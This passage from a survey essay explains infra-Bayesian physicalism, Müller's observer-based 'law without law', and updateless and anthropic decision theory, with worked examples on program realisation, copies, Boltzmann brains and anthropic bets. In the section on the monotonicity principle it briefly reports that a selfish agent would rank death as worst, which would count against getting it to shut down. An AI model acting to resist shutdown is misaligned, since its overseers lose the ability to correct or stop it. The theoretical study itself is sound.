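Whether the rock runs the chess program still depends on the hypothesis. Someone could propose that the molecules in a rock do depend on the program, and could choose the details to fit everything the rock has done. Filan asks how much work it takes to specify the links between programs and physics. Kosoy replies that the prior includes hypotheses with all sorts of links, and others with none, and that the agent's evidence narrows them down. Where evidence can't decide, the contrived hypothesis is at a disadvantage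 because it is longer, since it has to specify which molecular motions go with which moves. The length of a mapping therefore matters here too, but it is a reason to doubt a claim about the world, not part of the definition of running a program.

### Why a single distribution fails

Suppose the reasoner instead gives the program's outputs ordinary probabilities, 1/2 each for 0 and 1, and the lamp ignores the program completely. We want the transform to allow that the program isn't running.

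Let m be the total weight on α = {0, 1}. Let r0 be the weight on output 0 with α = {0}, and r1 the weight on output 1 with α = {1}. Relabelling everything as 0 deletes r1 and leaves m + r0 on output 0, which the hypothesis limits to 1/2. Relabelling everything as 1 gives the same limit for m + r1. Adding the two gives

2m + r0 + r1 ≤ 1

In a full probability distribution, m + r0 + r1 = 1, so m has to be 0. The program therefore runs under every full distribution, although nothing physical depends on it. This failure doesn't affect every contribution, since one with a total of 1/2 can put all its weight on α = {0, 1}. The same problem arises when the reasoner is certain of the answer. If the reasoner is sure that 2 + 2 is 4, then α can't include a universe where it is 5, so the world always computes 2 + 2.

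With Knightian uncertainty, the set includes one distribution that puts all its weight on 0 and another that puts all its weight on 1, so relabelling is never limited by a fixed amount of probability. In the discussion of Kosoy and Appel's post, Kosoy concludes that asking whether the universe runs a program is meaningful only if we have Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

### Finer descriptions

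The 0.4 in the lamp example is only an upper limit. Br(Θ) also contains contributions in which α is always {y}, so every program runs. *Proofs Part I* shows that this is possible under every hypothesis.

The reason is that a more detailed description may reveal a new difference between the outputs. Suppose the original states recorded only whether the lamp was on or off, but in both cases its base is slightly warm when the output is 0 and slightly cool when it is 1. With four states instead of two, the distributions for the two outputs no longer overlap, so the distance between them rises to 1 and the program certainly runs. The coarse description was correct but omitted the base's temperature, so it had to leave this possibility open.

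Kosoy and Appel prove that moving to a richer set of states can reveal that more programs run, but never that fewer do. The extra detail doesn't always reveal more programs. For example, if the light's colour is random and depends only on whether the lamp is on, we can fill in the colour without consulting any program, and the conclusions about programs stay the same.

The reasoner can therefore be certain that a program runs but never that it doesn't, because there might always be a finer level of physics underneath. (In the original version of IBP, this has strange consequences for what an agent can want.)

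### Averaging hypotheses

The order in which we combine and transform a prior's hypotheses matters. Suppose that under hypothesis A, the lamp is on exactly when the program outputs 1, and under hypothesis B, it is on exactly when the program outputs 0. The program certainly runs under each hypothesis.

Averaging A and B with equal weights before applying the transform makes the lamp's probabilities the same for either output. If the output is 1, the lamp is on with probability 1/2, from A, and off with probability 1/2, from B. If the output is 0, the probabilities are again 1/2 each. Both hypotheses agree that the lamp's state depends on the program's output, but averaging removes this dependence, so the transform allows the program to be unrealised with probability 1.

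Kosoy and Appel avoid this by transforming each hypothesis first, then dropping its physical states and averaging what is left:

Br(prior) = Σ weight(i) × Br(Θi) without Φi

They prove that giving each hypothesis its own states before averaging has the same effect. "Lamp on under A" and "lamp on under B" are then different states, so the state includes the wiring and nothing cancels out in the averaging. The weights should come from a simplicity prior, but they leave constructing it for later work. Kosoy suggests building one like the universal prior, from machines that can consult an oracle, with Knightian uncertainty about the oracle's answers.

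### How an agent finds itself

The programs on the list could be anything, but the important ones for an agent are its own code run on different inputs. The code, G, takes a history h of observations and actions and outputs the next action. For each h, "G run on h" is a program on the list. If the world runs that program, it contains the agent with exactly the experiences in h.

Kosoy gives Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own code with the red room as input, and compares the case where the code outputs "lift the left hand" with the case where it outputs "lift the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts the red room. Some hypotheses may predict both a red room and a green one, because the world runs the code on both inputs.

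This doesn't require a bridge rule or a locator in any hypothesis. The agent needs only its own source code, which a program can always obtain by a standard trick called quining. The ring of four cells doesn't contain such an agent, since its history would be the same whatever the output of the agent's code. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the same method to find which copies of an agent a quantum world contains.

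### Scoring a policy

The agent chooses a complete policy in advance, specifying an action for every possible history, and doesn't revise its prior as data arrive. The loss can depend on which programs run and what they output, but not on physical states, because those states differ between hypotheses. A selfish agent assigns losses to runs of its own code on pleasant or unpleasant histories. An agent that wants diamonds assigns losses to programs that simulate some physics in which "diamond" is defined.

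To score a policy π, the agent takes three steps:

1. Compute Br(prior) as above.
2. Keep only the contributions that give no weight to cases where the code's output differs from π.
3. Take the worst-case expected loss over the contributions that remain.

The agent then picks the policy with the lowest score.

In simple cases, this procedure leads to the same decisions as Bayes' rule. Suppose world A has a prior weight of 0.9 and shows the agent a red room with probability 0.1 and otherwise a green one. World B has a prior weight of 0.1 and always shows a red room. On seeing red, the agent must bet on one of the worlds, and it later loses 1 if the bet was wrong. The policy of betting on A has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the policy of betting on B has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The agent should therefore bet on B. It would make the same bet if it had updated, since B's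 posterior is 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53. A world that never runs the agent's code adds the same amount to every policy's score, so the agent can ignore it.

Kosoy and Appel prove a general version for worlds with a clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings. In these worlds, the score equals the ordinary worst-case expected loss, as long as nothing in the world simulates the agent on histories that don't happen.

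The rule in step 2 applies to a history only if the world also runs the agent's code on every earlier part of it, and the remembered actions are ones the code really outputs. Without these conditions, the policy would also have to cover cases where someone runs the code on a false memory of an experiment, so the agent could never rely on its memory and could never learn. The rule requires logical rather than physical continuity, so an agent that wakes from a general anaesthetic with its record intact still meets the conditions. If the agent uses an outside computer, the rule also requires that the computer has given correct results so far. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the definition tentative because they have proved little about it.

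### The 2025 revision

The original bridge transform never lets the agent conclude that a program isn't running. Ogren and Kosoy call this transform liberal and add a conservative one that lets it do so.

A transform should produce a computationalist hypothesis, which is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, α), with no physical states, that meets two conditions. First, in every pair with positive weight, y must belong to α. Second, if we relabel the computational universes and delete any weight that falls outside α, the result must still belong to the hypothesis. The second condition means that nobody can know that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something computes it. For example, if α contains the universes 1, 2 and 3, a hypothesis that allows 1 to be correct must also allow 2 and 3.

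Consequently, if one program's output determines whether another program runs, the world contains information about that output. Suppose a server starts a chess program only if a lottery program outputs 0. Whether the chess program runs then indicates whether the lottery program's output was 0, so the world must at least partly run the lottery program. If 0 and 1 are its only possible outputs, the world runs it fully.

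A larger α means that the physical world settles less. The conservative transform takes the output of the liberal one and keeps only the contributions whose sets α can't grow any further. It then adds whatever the relabelling condition and averaging require. In effect, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. For the full probability distributions that each transform allows, the probability that the program is unrealised is as follows:

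| Case | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp that partly depends on a program | anywhere from 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The rock that ignores a program | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 |

Only the conservative transform supports the ordinary judgement that the rock isn't playing chess. The liberal transform merely permits it.

Ogren and Kosoy also prove that averaging or intersecting computationalist hypotheses produces another computationalist hypothesis, and that the conservative transform leaves them unchanged. They show that each one is the conservative transform of some joint belief about programs and physics. They regard these results as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

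The drawback of the conservative transform is that narrowing a hypothesis can add a possibility that the wider hypothesis had excluded, which never happens under the liberal transform. This can happen even with one program and a world with a single physical state. If the reasoner knows nothing about the program's output, the conservative transform implies that the program definitely isn't running, since there is nothing physical for it to affect. If the reasoner then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program definitely is running, even though the physical state is the same.

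It is therefore unclear which transform is right. Ogren and Kosoy propose drawing up a list of properties that only one transform could satisfy, which might confirm one of these two or lead to a third.

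## What infra-Bayesian physicalism solves, avoids and leaves open

Both versions of the bridge transform start from a joint belief about physics and program outputs, so how much IBP achieves depends on where that belief comes from.

### Whether the bridge rule has only moved

IBP hypotheses don't have to specify how physical states turn into pixel values, so the true laws of physics don't lose weight because of a long bridge rule. This weakens the threat from Mu, whose simulation of Kappa's surroundings was shorter than the true hypothesis only because the true hypothesis had to include such a rule. Kosoy and Appel think such attacks would still be possible under IBP, but that the simulation wouldn't have an overwhelming advantage. IBP also makes it harder to single out the moment when the towel covers the camera. Kosoy and Appel estimate that a hypothesis in which physics changes once the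 agent sees only black needs about as many extra bits as the agent's own source code.

The joint belief still has to connect the agent's code to physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* assumes this connection by including the agent's policy as a term in its rule for how the world evolves. This puts the agent into the hypothesis explicitly, much as a bridge rule would. The paper also outlines a more realistic version, which would add physics calculations to the list of programs, such as one that checks whether the 11th decimal digit of a certain quantity in quantum field theory is 7. The hypothesis would tie physical states to these calculations without mentioning the agent. The link to the agent would come from a "theory of origin", an account of how the agent arises in that universe, but nobody has formalised this idea.

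To use such a hypothesis, a reasoner would have to work out which calculations in physics would have different results if its own code gave a different output. It would have to recognise its code inside a simulated universe, so the problem of finding the observer remains, now as a problem in mathematics. I think this is a real gain only in description length.

A bridge rule adds bits to every hypothesis, but a link that follows from the laws and the agent's code adds none, however hard it is to derive. A reasoner that can't derive the link must either assume it, which adds bits, or remain ignorant of whether the world contains the reasoner.

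### A prior that is still a sketch

Kosoy has since outlined the universal prior that the original work on IBP left for later. Each hypothesis is a machine that can consult two oracles about the outputs of programs, one answering according to a computational universe y and the other according to another, y′. The machine also reads random bits and "ambiguous" bits, which represent Knightian uncertainty. Given that y is correct, it has to decide whether the physical world rules out y′. It may answer yes only if it has made a query to which the two oracles gave different answers.

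For example, a machine that describes a lamp wired to program P queries both oracles for P's output and returns no if they disagree. If it never queries them about a chess program, it can't rule out a universe in which only the chess program's output is different, so the world it describes doesn't run that program.

This outline specifies the form of a hypothesis but includes no proof that the resulting prior has the guarantees that make the universal prior attractive. Kosoy's overview of the wider research programme, *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, still lists a universal prior that respects limits on computing power as a research direction.

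Such a prior would also depend on the reference machine. In the grid whose halves never interact, the filled world may run programs that the empty one doesn't. An agent can ignore this difference if it doesn't care about those programs, but if it does, the choice of machine alone still determines the odds between the two worlds.

### Copies, and worlds where everything happens

Running the same program again on the same input settles no further fact about computations, so it leaves α unchanged. Neither the insulation in Bostrom's copper wires nor the thickness of a circuit therefore affects α. Like the lamp that partly depends on a program, a computer with unreliable gates runs the program with some probability, so we don't need to posit fractions of an experience. The drawback, which Bostrom pointed out, is that an agent whose losses depend only on α assigns no extra loss to a second copy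 of a brain in pain.

Copies that see different things do show up in α. For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel propose counting only the best-off copy's loss. Suppose an ordinary world has weight 0.001, and a world in which every possible sequence of observations happens to some copy has weight 0.999. In the ordinary world, one policy gives a loss of 0.2 and another 0.6. In the other world, some copy has a loss of 0 whatever the policy. The weighted losses are 0.0002 and 0.0006, so the agent picks the first policy, just as it would if the ordinary world were the only one.

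Worlds of this kind ruined the predictions of the large ensembles. Under IBP they don't affect the decision, though their weight stays at 0.999. IBP replaces a measure over observers with a rule for choosing policies, and that rule doesn't indicate which world is real. If eternal inflation produces every possible history, a selfish IBP agent would act as if the theory were false. That may be good enough for action, but it doesn't help a cosmologist who wants to know whether the theory is true.

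The rule also makes the agent rely on small worlds. Suppose the agent reads a thermometer and then bets on one of Bostrom's two theories, which put the temperature of the background radiation at 2.7 and 3.1 kelvin. In a universe large enough to contain copies of the agent with both readings, trusting the thermometer makes some copies win whichever theory is true. Betting against it does too, because the few copies with wrong readings then win. If only the best-off copy counts, the two policies are equally good. The agent trusts its thermometer only because its prior also includes smaller worlds, where a wrong reading probably never occurs.

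### Why more computation can never be worse

In the original version of IBP, running more programs can never increase an agent's loss. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. This holds because the liberal transform never rules out that a program is running.

Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It likes red and dislikes green, and it would rather not exist than see only green. The agent judges each case by the worst that its beliefs allow, and those beliefs always allow for further programs that it hasn't noticed:

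| Experiences known to occur | Loss the agent starts with | Loss that affects its choices |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| red only | 0 | 0.5 |
| green only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When neither experience is known to occur, the agent has to allow for the possibility that only the green room is experienced, which has a loss of 1. Its preference for not existing over seeing only green therefore doesn't affect its actions.

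For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome and an extra copy is never bad, which Kosoy and Appel note would count against getting such an agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about the world at large, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery can't make things worse. Humans don't seem to have preferences like these. Kosoy and Appel give four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

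- Perfect physicalists obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make us so, and we may need a separate theory of agents that regard themselves as special in a physical universe.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- Nobody has died before, so an agent can never be sure what death is like. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death no longer ranks as the worst outcome.
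- The principle is right, and we should accept its odd consequences.

Kosoy later developed a variant similar to the first response, for an AI that treats its user as a privileged observer. Each hypothesis includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations. This removes the restriction on losses, but the map is a bridge rule, and its length again counts against the hypothesis.

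The third response seems the weakest because it explains a preference about death as a belief about what follows it. Someone can be certain that death is the end and still prefer it to prolonged torture.

### The price of the conservative transform

Ogren and Kosoy develop the second response with their conservative transform, which removes the monotonicity principle so that an agent can prefer that a program not run. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and warned that it would break the link between better information and narrower conclusions.

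Ogren and Kosoy's counterexample is the world with one program and a single physical state, where becoming certain of the program's output switches the verdict from "not running" to "running". This matters for decisions because learning a mathematical fact can then raise the worst-case loss. If the loss is 1 when the program runs and 0 when it doesn't, the worst-case loss is 0 for a reasoner who doesn't know the output and 1 for one who does. Under the liberal transform, the worst-case loss would be 1 from the start, and narrowing a hypothesis could never raise it.

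The conservative transform doesn't make it easier to discover what a world computes. Kosoy remarks that even in the new version, an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. When the transform implies that a program isn't running, it does so because the hypothesis contains no physical trace of the program's output, and observation can't confirm that there is no such trace.

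### Whether running a program is an objective fact

Under either transform, a hypothesis that asserts a mathematical fact also implies that the world computes that fact. What a world computes therefore seems to depend on who is describing it. Suppose two reasoners consider the same lifeless universe, in which nothing depends on the value of 7 × 9. If one is certain that the value is 63 and the other doesn't know it, the universe computes 7 × 9 under the first reasoner's description but need not under the second's.

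Kosoy and Appel offer a partial reply. A reasoner is part of the physical world, so once it learns the answer, the world contains that answer in the reasoner's memory. A second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist has to agree. This also makes the counterexample to the conservative transform less strange, since an agent can't learn the answer without creating a physical record of it.

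The reply works for a reasoner inside the world being described, but not for the lifeless universe, where neither reasoner's memory exists. A prior has to cover worlds like that too, and an objective account of them would need to start from a standard amount of mathematical ignorance. Kosoy and Appel leave the question open and would like a formal theory of when two agents agree about what a world computes.

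The transform also doesn't depend on how faint a trace a program's output leaves. Suppose a pointer stands at 0 if a program outputs 0, and at 1/n of a metre if it outputs 1. The exact position reveals the output however large n is, so the world runs the program. In the limit as n grows, both positions are 0 and the world can fail to run the program. Kosoy and Appel show that the transform has no such jumps when all the sets are finite, but can have them in continuous worlds.

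### A test on quantum mechanics

The most detailed application so far is to quantum mechanics. In the model of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an agent with a policy and a memory tape interacts with a quantum environment. The joint quantum state of the agent and environment never collapses. A physical state, in the sense of IBP, lists an outcome for every possible measurement of this joint system. The outcomes of each measurement, taken alone, follow the Born rule, and the model places no further constraint on the correlations between measurements.

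The highest probability that the agent never has a certain experience can be lower than the Born rule's probability of not having it, as a single qubit (a two-state quantum system) shows. Suppose the qubit gives 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and the agent records the result and then takes one of two actions. Some joint measurement of the qubit and the memory gives "yes" with probability 2/3 under the agent's actual policy, but never gives "yes" under any policy that takes the other action after a 0. A "yes" therefore reveals what the agent does after a 0, which means that the world runs the agent's code on that input. The code can go unrealised on that input only when the outcome is "no", so the highest probability that the agent never sees a 0 is at most 1/3, while the Born rule gives 1/2.

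Both results can occur for different copies of the agent, as in the many-worlds interpretation, though not every branch has to exist. A weaker match with the Born rule holds. The highest probability that an experience never happens is close to 1 if the experience is very unlikely under the Born rule, and close to 0 if it is very likely. Long records with the wrong statistics are therefore only a minor problem, unlike when branches are simply counted.

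The mismatch can still affect decisions. Suppose the agent loses nothing if the qubit gives 0 but has a permanent loss of 1 if it gives 1. The expected loss is 1/2 under the Born rule but at most 1/3 under IBP, because IBP counts the loss as 0 whenever the copy that sees 0 exists. An IBP agent would prefer this gamble to a certain loss of 0.4, and most physicists would not. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the difference in average loss disappears over time, so only irreversible events cause lasting disagreement.

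The bridge transform checks every function from computational universes to computational universes, including ones that scramble the outputs of unrelated programs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes this choice as not fully principled. Its proofs mostly need only the ability to move from any universe to any other, so the results might still hold under a better definition. Kosoy adds that someone still has to recheck them for the version without monotonicity.

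The number of functions is also a practical obstacle. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give 1,024 computational universes, 2^1,024 possible sets α and 2^10,240 functions to check. There may be shortcuts, but Kosoy and Appel left the computational complexity of the transform for later work.

### The missing theory of learning

Ogren and Kosoy call the lack of a learning theory the biggest hole in IBP. The usual goal of such a theory is a bound on regret, the difference between an agent's results and those it could have expected had it known the true hypothesis from the start. If regret grows more slowly than time, average regret over time goes to zero. Kosoy and Appel argued that hypotheses without bridge rules should be quicker to learn, but only a regret bound could confirm this.

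The physical world is full of traps, irreversible choices that can rule out low regret. *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* gives an example with two environments. In the first, action A leads to a reward of −1 forever and action B to +1 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't find out which environment it is in without taking an action it can't undo, so no policy has low regret in both.

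Kosoy has sketched a way around them, in which the agent learns about mathematics instead of physics. During training, it runs programs on a computer it trusts and ignores the side effects. A mistaken calculation does no lasting harm, so the agent can experiment freely. It then uses what it has learned to plan according to a fixed prior over physical worlds. But this makes the unfinished prior more important, since the guarantee would cover only the agent's mathematical beliefs and would not correct any bad weights on physical worlds.

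Progress in 2025 and 2026 has been on using sets of probability distributions in learning. This work includes *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The newest results are in Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). In their setting, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of probability distributions, and in each round an adversary picks one from the true hypothesis's set. The learner competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will pick.

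Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of these problems with linear rewards and constraints. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds brings only about ten times as much regret. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for them is very unlikely to exist.

These results show that a learner can cope with hypotheses that only partly describe its surroundings, and any hypothesis about a world larger than the reasoner must be partial in this way. But the results assume that the arms and outcomes are fixed in advance and that the learner always knows which outcome it has seen. A physicalist agent would have to learn without either assumption, and no regret bound for such an agent seems to have appeared yet.

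## Approaches that do without a prior over worlds

Infra-Bayesian physicalism still needs a prior over hypotheses about physics, and nobody has finished constructing one. Researchers have tried to avoid this task in two ways. One approach starts from observers and derives worlds from them, while the other keeps the worlds but treats their weights as part of an agent's preferences.

### A law for observer states

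Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, starts from the question "What will I see next?" His basic object is the observer state, a finite string of bits that holds everything in an observer's memory and senses at one moment, conscious or not. One can think of it as a scan of a brain in all the detail that affects how it works. He postulates that an observer in state x moves next to x0 or x1, and that the chance of the next bit being b is

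P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

Here P is the universal prior over data streams, normalised so that the two chances add up to 1. The formula has no term for a world or for laws of physics.

Solomonoff offered the same formula as advice about what to believe, and Müller treats it as a law of nature. In Müller's example, an insect crawling along the edge of a table has a large chance of moving into a state of falling, even if it is too stupid to hold beliefs. That chance depends only on the information in the insect's nervous system.

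### How a world appears

Let μ be any computable probability distribution over streams of bits, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. Müller proves that, with probability at least 2^-K(μ), the observer's chances converge to those of μ. The proof has two steps:

1. The universal prior gives any set of streams at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it.
2. By Solomonoff's convergence theorem, the streams on which the universal prior's predictions converge to those of μ have probability 1 under μ. They therefore have probability at least 2^-K(μ) under the observer's law.

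An observer for whom this happens can predict the future by modelling a computation that generates μ. That computation starts in a simple state, follows short rules, reads random bits, and contains much more than the observer's data. Müller identifies it with the external world, and its starting state with the big bang. The world is a useful approximation, because the observer's state alone still determines the chances of what comes next.

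For a world like ours, the theorem guarantees only a tiny probability, 2^-20,000 if the laws take 16,000 bits and the locator takes 4,000. A program that prints zeros forever is far shorter, so its guaranteed probability is much higher. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an observer who starts with no data will probably come to see stars and planets. Müller also doesn't know whether convergence to some computable distribution is certain. The theorem does provide a minimum probability that halves with each extra bit of program length, much like a prior over worlds. Because μ describes the observer's own data, its program must also locate the observer, and the bits this takes lower the minimum further.

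In the example of the towel over the camera, a reasoner with a prior over data streams seemed too ready to believe that physics changes when every pixel goes black. In this theory, if the observer's law gives such a change a sizeable probability, the change really has that chance of happening to the observer, so expecting it is not a mistake.

### Agreement between observers

Suppose Alice has come to see a simple world and meets Bob in it. She can use a locator to extract Bob's state from the physics and calculate how likely her world makes each of his next states. But Bob's own chances follow from his state alone, and the postulate doesn't require them to match the ones Alice calculates. Alice might be almost certain to watch Bob see the sun rise while Bob has a much smaller chance of seeing it.

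Müller proves that the two sets of chances converge as Bob's string grows, with probability 1 according to Alice's world. Bob's memories contain evidence of that world's laws, so universal induction from his memories eventually makes the same predictions as the laws. The theorem assumes that Bob never dies and never forgets anything.

A very simple Bob may not share Alice's world. If his state takes 2,000 bits to describe, while the laws and his locator take 20,000, his state doesn't contain enough information to single out those laws. His experiences will then probably differ from the ones Alice watches him have. Müller first called the Bob Alice sees a "probabilistic zombie" and later a "changeling". Someone still has the experiences Alice sees, but that person is a very unlikely continuation of the Bob she knew. Müller argues for this threshold informally but doesn't fully prove it.

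The theory also implies that an observer's experience never ends. If a meteorite has a 99 percent chance of hitting Bob, Alice will probably see him die, but Bob's own experience continues because the postulate always supplies a next state. Müller can't say what that experience would contain. He suspects the impact would erase much of Bob's memory, but the theory can't yet represent such erasure.

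### Boltzmann brains and simulations

Müller imagines a universe with one Bob on a planet and 10^90 Boltzmann brains that are in exactly Bob's state but are about to experience disorder. Counting copies gives odds of 10^90 to 1 that Bob's next experience will be disordered. Under the postulate, the number of copies is irrelevant. The rest of the argument follows the calculation for UDASSA and implies that the Boltzmann brains are the changelings. Bob should therefore expect his orderly life to continue.

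Under UDASSA, Bob would conclude that he is an ordinary observer. Müller says there is no fact about which copy Bob is, because Bob is the state that all the copies share. It follows that cosmologists can't reject a theory merely because it predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) generalizes the theory so that any universal method of induction could supply the chances and the states need not be strings of bits. It opens with a dying patient who has paid for a brain scan and asks whether they will wake up in the computer simulation. The doctor calls this a non-question because the physical facts, a human being now and a running computer later, are already known. Müller thinks the question deserves an answer because the patient is about to undergo the experiment, even though nobody else can check the result.

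Müller argues that switching off a simulation that runs without outside interference doesn't end its inhabitants' experiences, because their next states follow from their present ones whether or not the computer is on. If a programmer interferes, for example by placing a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to a simulated woman's house, the woman on the screen sees the rabbit, but the subject who was there before probably continues in a world without one. On the same grounds, Müller rejects the argument that we should expect to be simulated if simulated minds outnumber biological ones.

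### Costs of starting from observers

This theory starts from the observer's data, so it has no missing likelihood. It also needs no observer count or cosmological measure. Implementation matters again when Alice wants to know which parts of her world are observers. She could choose a rule that reads Bob's state off a rock, but the rule would have to contain that state. The rock would then be a changeling, for the same reason that a Boltzmann brain found by searching for Bob's exact state is one. The rule's length therefore distinguishes brains from rocks, as it did when labellings had weights.

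The choice of universal machine is still a problem. Müller had already shown how hard it is to average over all machines, so he counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. He compares this to the loss of determinism in quantum theory. Nature may not contain enough structure to fix the numerical chances, just as it doesn't contain enough to fix the outcome of a measurement.

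The position is consistent, but it constrains the probabilities of single events very little. For any given next bit, some universal machine assigns almost any probability, and the machines' predictions are only guaranteed to converge in the long run. The patient's question about one awakening concerns a single event of this kind. The conclusion about Boltzmann brains is more robust, since only a machine with a great deal of special information built in could reverse it, but such machines exist and the postulates don't exclude them.

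The gap Müller most wants to close in his 2017 theory is that observers never forget. Each state contains all the earlier ones, which is not true of people. He has sketched what might happen if an observer could sometimes lose a bit and return to an earlier state. In a Bell test, an observer who forgets the runs that lower the score could see a score of 100 percent, while quantum mechanics allows only about 85 percent. Forgetting might therefore help to explain why scores in Bell tests exceed the classical limit, but it doesn't explain why they don't exceed the quantum limit.

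Others have overstated what the approach has achieved. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) acknowledges that the original sometimes presented proposed solutions as established results and equated algorithmic probabilities too directly with quantum ones. It now describes the approach as an active research programme.

### Weights as degrees of caring

After UDASSA, Dai went on to develop updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it doesn't ask which observer it is. It chooses a policy π, which assigns an action to every possible input, so as to maximise

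Σ w(W) × u(W, π)

The sum runs over worlds W, where w(W) is the weight of W and u(W, π) is the value of what happens in W if everything that runs the agent's program follows π. The agent never removes a world or changes its weight when data arrive. Data still affect what the agent does, because the action that π assigns to an input matters only in worlds where something runs the program on that input.

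The weights in this formula need not be probabilities. If we double a world's weight and halve every value in it, the agent makes the same choices, so we can't use its behaviour to separate how likely a world is from how much the agent cares about it. Dai has wavered between reading the weights as amounts of existence and as degrees of caring. The second reading doesn't require an objectively correct universal machine. It also permits exceptions to the weights that program length would give, such as ignoring the thickness of a mind's circuits.

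### A bet between copies

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) applies a related idea to the dispute between SIA and SSA. In its example, a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. The problem is to determine the most each person should pay for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

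SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3, and SSA gives it 1/2 if the reference class contains only the people in the experiment. Long-run frequencies don't settle which probability is right. In 1,000 runs, about 500 people appear after heads and 1,000 after tails. If everyone guesses tails, about two thirds of the guesses are right, but the right guesses all occur in about half of the runs.

Armstrong leaves the coin at 1/2 and asks what the copies want. Because they are identical, they will all make the same choice, so each can treat the decision as a choice for every copy. If the price is x pounds, the gains are:

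| What each copy values | Heads | Tails | Expected gain | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain of all copies | −x | 2(1 − x) | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| Average gain of all copies | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

At 60p, copies that care about the total expect to gain 10p and should buy, as if they accepted SIA. Copies that care about the average agree with them about the coin but expect to lose 10p and should refuse, as if they accepted SSA.

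How much selfish copies will pay depends on whom they count as themselves. Suppose the person created after heads could have been either of two people, with equal probability. A copy who places no value on the world where only the other person exists will pay up to £2/3. A copy who regards whichever person exists after heads as themselves will pay up to £1/2.

The reference class problem also has a counterpart here. If copies that value the average include 10 bystanders in it, the most they will pay rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 as more bystanders are added. Enlarging the reference class under SSA shifts the probabilities in a similar way. The shift is less puzzling in this case because people are used to the idea that whom you care about affects what you should do.

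For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong uses beliefs that come true if everyone involved holds them. If two similar agents both believe "we will choose alike", they often will. If they both believe "we will choose differently", they will probably reason in the same way and choose alike, making the belief false. He leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains from cooperating.

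### Which difficulties remain

Armstrong's theory does away with the probability of being a particular observer, but it takes the ordinary probabilities of worlds as given, so it still needs a prior over worlds. Dai's formula also has a weight for every world, so someone has to decide which worlds to include and in what language to describe them.

An agent that follows these theories can choose without the missing likelihood by considering where its decision has effects. To do this, it must know which physical systems run its program. Rocks cause less trouble here than before. Even if we label a rock's states so that it "buys" the coupon, nothing in the rock's history depends on the purchase, so the rock adds the same amount to the value of every policy. But an agent that cares about experiences for their own sake still has to decide whether the rock has experiences.

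How to count becomes a question of values, as it did in Tomasik's example of copies that each help one person. He considers their greater impact in crowded worlds a prudential reason to act as if the multiverse is large, not evidence that it is.

Armstrong says that infinite numbers of observers cause no special trouble if utilities are bounded or if the agent has finitely many options. Bounded utilities help, but having finitely many options doesn't seem to be enough, because giving £1 to each of infinitely many copies and giving £2 to each both produce an infinite total. An agent that values the average can tell these two options apart. But if half the copies gain and half lose, the average depends on the order in which we count them, and the agent needs something like a cosmological measure to state what it wants.

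### Whether preferences are any less arbitrary

Treating the weights on worlds as preferences doesn't obviously constrain them. An updateless agent could care only about worlds where gravity stops tomorrow and spend everything it owns preparing for that. When gravity continues, a Bayesian who had been sure it would stop has to admit a mistake, but the updateless agent can answer that it never cared about worlds where gravity continues. Its preferences may seem strange, but we can't say that the evidence has refuted them.

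Defenders can reply that the weights were already unconstrained, as with the two machines that disagree about the right half of the grid. If the weights are preferences, nobody has to claim that one machine is correct. An agent's preferences must also be consistent, and the agent must still endorse them on reflection. Hardly anyone who considered the gravity weights would find that they care that way. Human values are complicated, and a person's weights can be just as complicated and need not follow from the shortest programs.

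This is a good reply if the aim is to make decisions, because two agents who disagree about whether to spend money on the right half of the grid can recognise that they want different things. It is much less satisfying for someone who wants to know what the right half contains. Each agent may be spending its money as it wishes if both versions of the grid exist, but if only one exists, an agent that cares about the other is paying for something that will never happen.
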